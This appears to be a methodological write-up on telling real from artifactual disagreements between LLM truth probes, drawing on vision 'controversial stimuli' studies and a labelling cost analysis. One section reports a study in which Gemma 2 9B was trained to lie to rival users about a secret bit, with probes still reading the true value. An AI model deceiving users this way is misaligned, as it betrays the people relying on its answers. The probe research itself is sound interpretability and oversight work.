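A classifier trained on the text alone can help find superficial causes of a split that nobody thought of. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* compares its probes with classifiers that use only the frequencies of three- to five-character sequences in the text. A researcher could train such a classifier to predict which of two truth probes gives the higher score. If it predicts this well on new texts, the split may depend on wording. It could still follow a real concept, since a concept can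 also come with typical words.

### Step 6: Replication

Finally, the researcher repeats the test with refitted probes, at neighbouring layers and in other templates. A real split should reappear in most of these settings, and any failures should follow a pattern, such as falling within a range of adjacent layers. A split that appears at only one layer and with only one random seed is much more likely to be an artifact.

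Repeating a result with new seeds is the easiest of these tests to pass. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) trained probes on Gemma 2 2B after teaching the model wrong answers. Over three seeds, the average AUC on MMLU was 0.996, with a standard deviation of 0.002. But the best layer was layer 2, which is very early for a model to have worked out whether an exam answer is right. The probes may be detecting something simpler, in which case all three seeds would share the same error.

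A split can also be real even if it doesn't replicate in another subject. Azizian and colleagues found that truth probes fitted to different tasks often have very different weights, so two probes that split on geography may not split on maths. The researcher then has to limit the description to geography.

### A known difference: truth and the prescribed answer

*The Truth Was Never Gone* contains a good example of a real split because its task separates the concepts by design. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit's value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

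The true bit and the prescribed answer therefore match in every ally trial, which the paper calls perfect aliasing, and are opposite in every rival trial, so only the rival trials can show which of the two a probe reads.

The main model was Gemma 2 9B, which the author trained by reinforcement learning until it lied to rivals in every test. In the last layer, a probe fitted to ally trials had an average AUC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, over three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of trial had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. An AUC of 0.006 means that the first probe ranks the trials almost perfectly in reverse, as a probe for the prescribed answer would, so it does not show that the model had stopped representing the truth.

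This split has the features that the protocol tests for. An ally trial and its matching rival trial differ in one word, so they form a minimal pair. The model answers with one of two letters, and the prompt assigns new letters to the two values in every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading a fixed letter. The split also varies across layers in an orderly way. In one run, the probe fitted to ally trials ranked rival trials correctly in the earlier layers, began to fail at layer 26 of 42, and stayed at 0.000 from layer 29 on. The other two runs were similar.

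Another experiment, on Llama 3.1 8B, shows how replication across templates can mislead. It used 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals, with a probe refitted for each one. The refitted probes' AUCs for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When a single probe, fitted under a reference instruction, scored all 14 variants, the AUCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. For one variant, the refitted probe and the fixed one were both perfect on new ally trials, but on rival trials the refitted probe had an AUC of 0.080 and the fixed one 0.986.

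Most of the variation between templates thus came from the refitting. A researcher who refits both candidate probes for every template can't tell a change in the model from a change in the probes, so it is best to report results for fixed and refitted probes side by side. On a task in which the model had to infer the bit, however, the AUC of fixed probes fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000.

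The ambiguity in the ally trials doesn't determine what the probe will read. Two other trained models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials. Only testing on rival trials could have shown this. Results also varied by seed. For an instructed Qwen 2.5 7B, three seeds gave AUCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531, so a single run could have misleadingly suggested either a reversed signal or none.

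The improvement may not come entirely from separating the two labels, since the probe fitted to both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples. The prompt also states the bit, so the probe may just read a copy of it. In a version where an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing two quantities, the probe stayed at chance up to layer 16 and then reached 1.000, which is evidence against copying. The author also knew in advance which concepts to compare, whereas researchers who start from a search must work out the difference themselves.

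### The Great Wall sentence and the token string

The results in this table are invented, like the rest of the running example. They show what a real split and an artifact might look like at each step.

| Step | "The Great Wall of China is visible to the naked eye from the Moon" | "harbour ;; 47 vel the the %% lattice" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Baseline | All ten copies of A answer "false" and all ten copies of B answer "true" | Six copies of A and five copies of B answer "true" |
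| 2. Repair | A rewording, "From the Moon, people can see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye", scores −1.9 and +1.5 | No clean version exists |
| 3. Confidence | The probabilities of "true" are 0.11 and 0.86 | The probabilities of "true" are 0.03 and 0.99 |
| 4. Prediction | The description "truth against common belief" gives 41 correct predictions out of 50, compared with 23 to 28 for the baseline pairs | No description predicts the split |
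| 5. Minimal pairs | With "Mars" for "the Moon", both answer "false"; with "a nearby hill", both answer "true"; a full stop changes nothing | Removing "%%" reverses B's answer |
| 6. Replication | The split holds at five neighbouring layers and in three templates | The split appears at one layer only |

The researcher would drop the token string at step 2 because it makes no claim and so cannot have a correct label, even though both probes are more confident about it than about the sentence.

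The minimal pairs for the sentence fit the description of A as following truth and B as following popular belief well. Changing "the Moon" to "Mars" leaves the sentence false but makes it a claim that few people believe, and only B changes its answer. Changing "the Moon" to "a nearby hill" makes the sentence true while people still believe it, and only A changes its answer.

But B might instead track how often people write a claim, because the Moon version is much more common than the Mars version. To tell which it tracks, the researcher needs a claim that people often repeat but hardly anyone believes, such as "The Moon is made of green cheese". If B labels that claim true, it probably tracks repetition. The Great Wall split would still be real, but the description of B would be wrong.

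## Spending trusted labels on split inputs

The tests in the previous section can give good evidence that a split is real, but choosing between the probes requires a trusted label for the correct answer. Vision researchers have used disagreements in this way to compare models of human sight, and their results show when such labels are informative.

### Images that divide two networks

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, wanted to know which neural networks recognise images the way people do. Accurate networks mostly agree on ordinary images, so the researchers generated images on which two networks disagreed. To make network A see a 7 and network B a 3, they maximised

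score = min{P_A(7), 1 − P_A(3), P_B(3), 1 − P_B(7)}

where P_A(7) is the probability that A gives to the image containing a 7. If A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.02 to 3, and B gives 0.90 to 3 and 0.05 to 7, the score is 0.90. The smallest of the four numbers sets the score, so extreme confidence in one network can't make up for doubt in the other. Each search started from random noise and changed the pixels step by step.

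Golan and colleagues formed all 36 possible pairs from nine networks trained on handwritten digits and chose 20 images for each pair. Thirty people rated these 720 images and 100 ordinary digits. For every image, they gave each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of being present, and could give zero to all ten. The researchers then measured how closely each network's probabilities correlated with these ratings.

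The best match was a generative network, which models what images of each digit look like and picks the digit that best explains the image. Most of the others were discriminative networks, which learn only to map images to labels. When a discriminative network disagreed with a generative one, people almost always recognised a digit in the image, and it was the one the generative network had picked. When two discriminative networks disagreed, people usually saw no digit in the image, which was evidence against both networks. Training a discriminative network on many images that weren't digits did not solve the problem.

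Most truth probes resemble the discriminative networks. Logistic regression learns to separate the activations of true and false statements, but not what natural activations look like. The digit experiment is therefore a reason to expect an unconstrained search on two such probes to return mostly artifacts.

A second experiment used seven networks that classify small photographs. Two groups of 30 people rated separate sets of 420 generated images, along with 60 ordinary photographs, and the two groups gave nearly identical results. The network that best matched the ratings this time was trained both to classify images and to model their distribution. No network in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of the other people's ratings did.

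### Keeping the inputs recognisable

A follow-up study, *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022), constrained the search so that every input was a face. It compared six networks with the same architecture but different training. Some had learned to identify people, for example, and one had learned to infer the settings of the graphics program that drew a face. Ninety people arranged pairs of faces by how different they looked. One group of 30 saw randomly generated faces, another saw pairs chosen to cover a wide range of differences, and the third saw faces optimised to make the networks disagree.

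No network was clearly best on either the random faces or the wide-ranging pairs. On the wide-ranging pairs, people agreed closely with each other, but all six networks came near the highest accuracy this agreement allowed. On the optimised faces, the network trained to recover the graphics settings was clearly best, and a second optimised set gave the same result. That network had an advantage, though, because the same program drew its training faces and the test faces.

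Golan and colleagues took two precautions that would also suit truth probes. They trained two copies of each network from different random starting weights and rewarded the search only when a network's copy predicted its judgments better than any rival did. This discourages the search from exploiting differences that come only from the starting weights. They also kept each of the 398 numbers that describe a face within 2 standard deviations of the average. This limit is looser than it sounds, because a face at the limit on every number lies about 40 standard deviations from the average in total, compared with about 20 for a typical face. People could still judge the results because the program always draws a face, whereas a search over tokens may not produce a statement.

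*Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives* (2026) gives further evidence that optimised faces separate models. The layers of different networks made similar predictions about random faces, but each network's layers formed a distinct cluster on the optimised sets.

Recognisable inputs and confident disagreement don't guarantee useful labels. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 object-like images intended to make pairs of networks disagree, and every image did. The average agreement between people and each of the four networks did not differ significantly from chance.

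### Why the input needs a definite answer

When two networks give conflicting answers, a person can't agree with both, so Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte conclude that the human response must be evidence against at least one. It can be evidence against both, as Kriegeskorte explains in the Zuckerman Institute interview about this research, *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models*. One network may classify an image as a 3 and another as a 7 when it looks like nothing to people.

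When two truth probes disagree about a statement that is either true or false, exactly one of them is right, so a trusted label always favours one probe over the other. If the text makes no claim, neither answer is right and a label can't favour either probe.

Even a meaningless image was informative in the digit experiment, because the researchers wanted to know what people see and "no digit" is an answer. A truth probe that can output only "true" or "false" has no equivalent output for gibberish.

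### What artifacts cost

Suppose that one of two candidate probes tracks truth better, and that it matches the trusted label on 90% of real splits. On artifact splits it matches only half the time, because its score there has nothing to do with truth. If a is the share of artifacts among the labelled inputs, its overall match rate is

p = 0.9 × (1 − a) + 0.5 × a

The researcher starts with even odds on which probe is better. A label that matches probe A multiplies the odds in A's favour by p/(1 − p), and a label that matches B divides them by the same number. Taking the natural logarithm of the odds turns these steps into additions and subtractions of ln(p/(1 − p)). The better probe gains this amount with probability p and loses it with probability 1 − p, so its expected gain per label is

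(2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p))

Odds of 99 to 1 are log odds of ln 99, or about 4.60. Dividing this by the expected gain gives the number of labels.

| Share of artifacts | Match rate of the better probe | Expected gain per label | Labels to reach 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 1.76 | 3 |
| 50% | 70% | 0.34 | 14 |
| 80% | 58% | 0.052 | 89 |

Halving the share of real splits roughly quadruples the number of labels needed, because the gain per label is roughly 2(2p − 1)² when p is near 0.5, and 2p − 1 is proportional to that share. With 90% artifacts, the researcher would need about 358 labels. If the match rate fell to exactly 50%, as it may have done for the object-like images, no number of labels would help.

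These numbers are averages. At a match rate of 70%, 14 labels give the right probe odds of 99 to 1 or better only about 58% of the time. Burns guesses that only one to three bits would remain to be settled, but that could take more than three labels, because a single label may supply much less than one bit.

A researcher who doesn't know the share of artifacts can also become far too confident. Suppose they assume a match rate of 90% and stop when one probe is three labels ahead. They will believe the odds that the leading probe is better are 9³, or 729 to 1. If 80% of the inputs are artifacts, the true odds are only about 2.6 to 1, and the worse probe will get three labels ahead first more than one time in four.

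### When annotators lean one way

The match rate on artifacts is 50% only if labels on nonsense favour neither probe. But annotators who have to choose between "true" and "false" may mostly choose "false" for a text that makes no sense. If the search returned only inputs that A classifies as true and B classifies as false, each "false" label counts for B.

Suppose A is the better probe and annotators mark 80% of artifacts "false". A then matches the label on only 20% of artifacts. With 50% artifacts, its overall match rate is 55%, and reaching odds of 99 to 1 takes about 229 labels. Once artifacts make up more than four-sevenths of the inputs (about 57%), the worse probe matches more labels, and collecting more labels makes the researcher more confident in it. With 80% artifacts, A's match rate is 34%, and the worse probe is the first to get three labels ahead about 88% of the time.

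The size of this lean is invented, but some evidence suggests that people's forced choices on odd text aren't random. In their study of language models, Golan and colleagues warned that people may rank two sentences inconsistently when both are unacceptable. Even so, people's choices showed shared preferences that the models did not explain. Participants judged how likely the sentences were, not whether they were true, so the study doesn't show which way annotators would lean when judging truth.

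One precaution is to search in both directions and label equal numbers of inputs from each. In the example with 80% artifacts, A would match 34% of the labels on inputs that it calls true and 82% on inputs that it calls false. The average is 58% again, so the lean no longer favours B. The large difference between the two directions also reveals the lean. This takes twice as much searching but no extra labels, and it works only if artifacts are about as common in both directions.

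### Letting annotators answer "no definite answer"

The most direct remedy is to give annotators a third option, "no definite answer", and leave those inputs out of the count. If annotators recognise every artifact, only real splits remain, and the researcher needs only about three true-or-false labels to reach odds of 99 to 1. Annotators still have to read the artifacts, so this takes about 5 inputs when half are artifacts and 13 when 80% are, compared with 14 and 89 without the third option. The researcher can also use the share of "no definite answer" responses to estimate how many artifacts the search produces.

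The saving in labels is smaller if annotators miss some artifacts. If they recognise only half of the artifacts and guess at random on the rest, the number of inputs to label rises from 13 to about 53.

Annotators can also use the option too often. In pilot runs for the photograph experiment, Golan and colleagues found that a minority of people rated every unnatural image as containing nothing. They then told participants that every image held hints of at least one category and offered a bonus for detecting objects that were hard to recognise. Such an instruction would be a mistake for truth probes, because it would push annotators to invent a claim where the text makes none.

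A better instruction is to reserve "no definite answer" for texts that make no checkable claim and to provide a separate "I don't know" for claims that the annotator can't check. If annotators wrongly decline a random fifth of the real splits, the researcher needs 25% more real splits to get the same number of labels. The loss is worse if annotators mostly decline hard statements, since the probes may really differ on those. Mixing in a few plain statements and a few strings of random tokens shows whether annotators use "no definite answer" properly.

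The option won't filter out every artifact. A long sum has a correct answer, but the probes' scores may hardly depend on that answer, as Poulis and colleagues found for sums with three operations. An annotator will label such a sum correctly, and one of the probes will match the label by luck.

### Screening before labelling

Researchers have to remove artifacts before labeling split inputs. The perplexity ceiling, the activation checks and the tests of whether a split follows a concept all lower the share of artifacts without using trusted labels on these inputs. For readable text, researchers can also measure both probes' AUC on similar statements whose truth they already know.

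Suppose the search returns 100 inputs, of which 80 are artifacts, and screening removes 64 of the artifacts and 4 of the 20 real splits. Half of the remaining 32 inputs are real splits, so the researcher needs about 14 labels instead of 89. Only about a third of the inputs pass screening, so the search has to return about 44 inputs to leave 14 to label.

Screening also takes time and removes some real splits, and it tends to reject misspelt, translated and unusual statements. If the probes differ mainly on such text, the labels will show which probe is better on ordinary sentences but not on the text where they differ most.

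### Labelling natural neighbours

If a split input is odd but seems meaningful, the researcher can label ordinary sentences with similar content instead. For example, "Moon wall visible naked eye" might be replaced with plain claims about what people can see from space. Both probes score these sentences first, and an annotator labels only those on which the probes still disagree, because labels on the others wouldn't help show which probe is right.

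Rescoring an input without its strange token, as in the repair step, also helps when the search started from a real sentence. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte recommend starting from random noise, because an image that starts as a real digit may keep features that people recognise but that neither network produced. Likewise, a search that starts from a real sentence may leave the claim readable while one strange token causes the split. Without rescoring, an annotator would then label a claim that had nothing to do with the disagreement.

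Most of the work is in writing or finding the sentences, and some real splits have no ordinary neighbours. The labels are also less independent than they look. Whatever made A right about one rewording of the Great Wall claim probably made it right about all of them. So if A matches the labels on five rewordings, the true odds may be closer to 9 to 1 than to the 9⁵ (about 59,000) to 1 that five independent labels would give. It is better to label one sentence on each of five subjects.

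### Keeping some labels for ordinary inputs

The probe that does better on split inputs isn't necessarily better on ordinary text. The generative network that matched people best on the generated images did worse than the discriminative networks on ordinary handwritten digits. The network that matched people best on ordinary photographs also wasn't the best overall. A researcher who wants to use a probe on ordinary text should therefore label some randomly chosen ordinary statements too.

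These labels barely help choose between the probes, which rarely disagree on ordinary text, but they let the researcher estimate how often each probe is wrong. If a probe gets all 20 texts in a random sample right, the researcher can be 95% confident that its error rate on that kind of text is below about 14%. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte used about one image in eight for this purpose, and also used people's accuracy on those images to help spot careless participants.

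Ordinary statements can also show that both probes are poor. When the probes disagree on a statement with a definite answer, exactly one of them is right, so one will usually match more labels than the other even if neither tracks truth. If the better probe matches only 60% of the labels after careful screening, both may be poor, and the researcher should look for a third candidate before collecting more labels.
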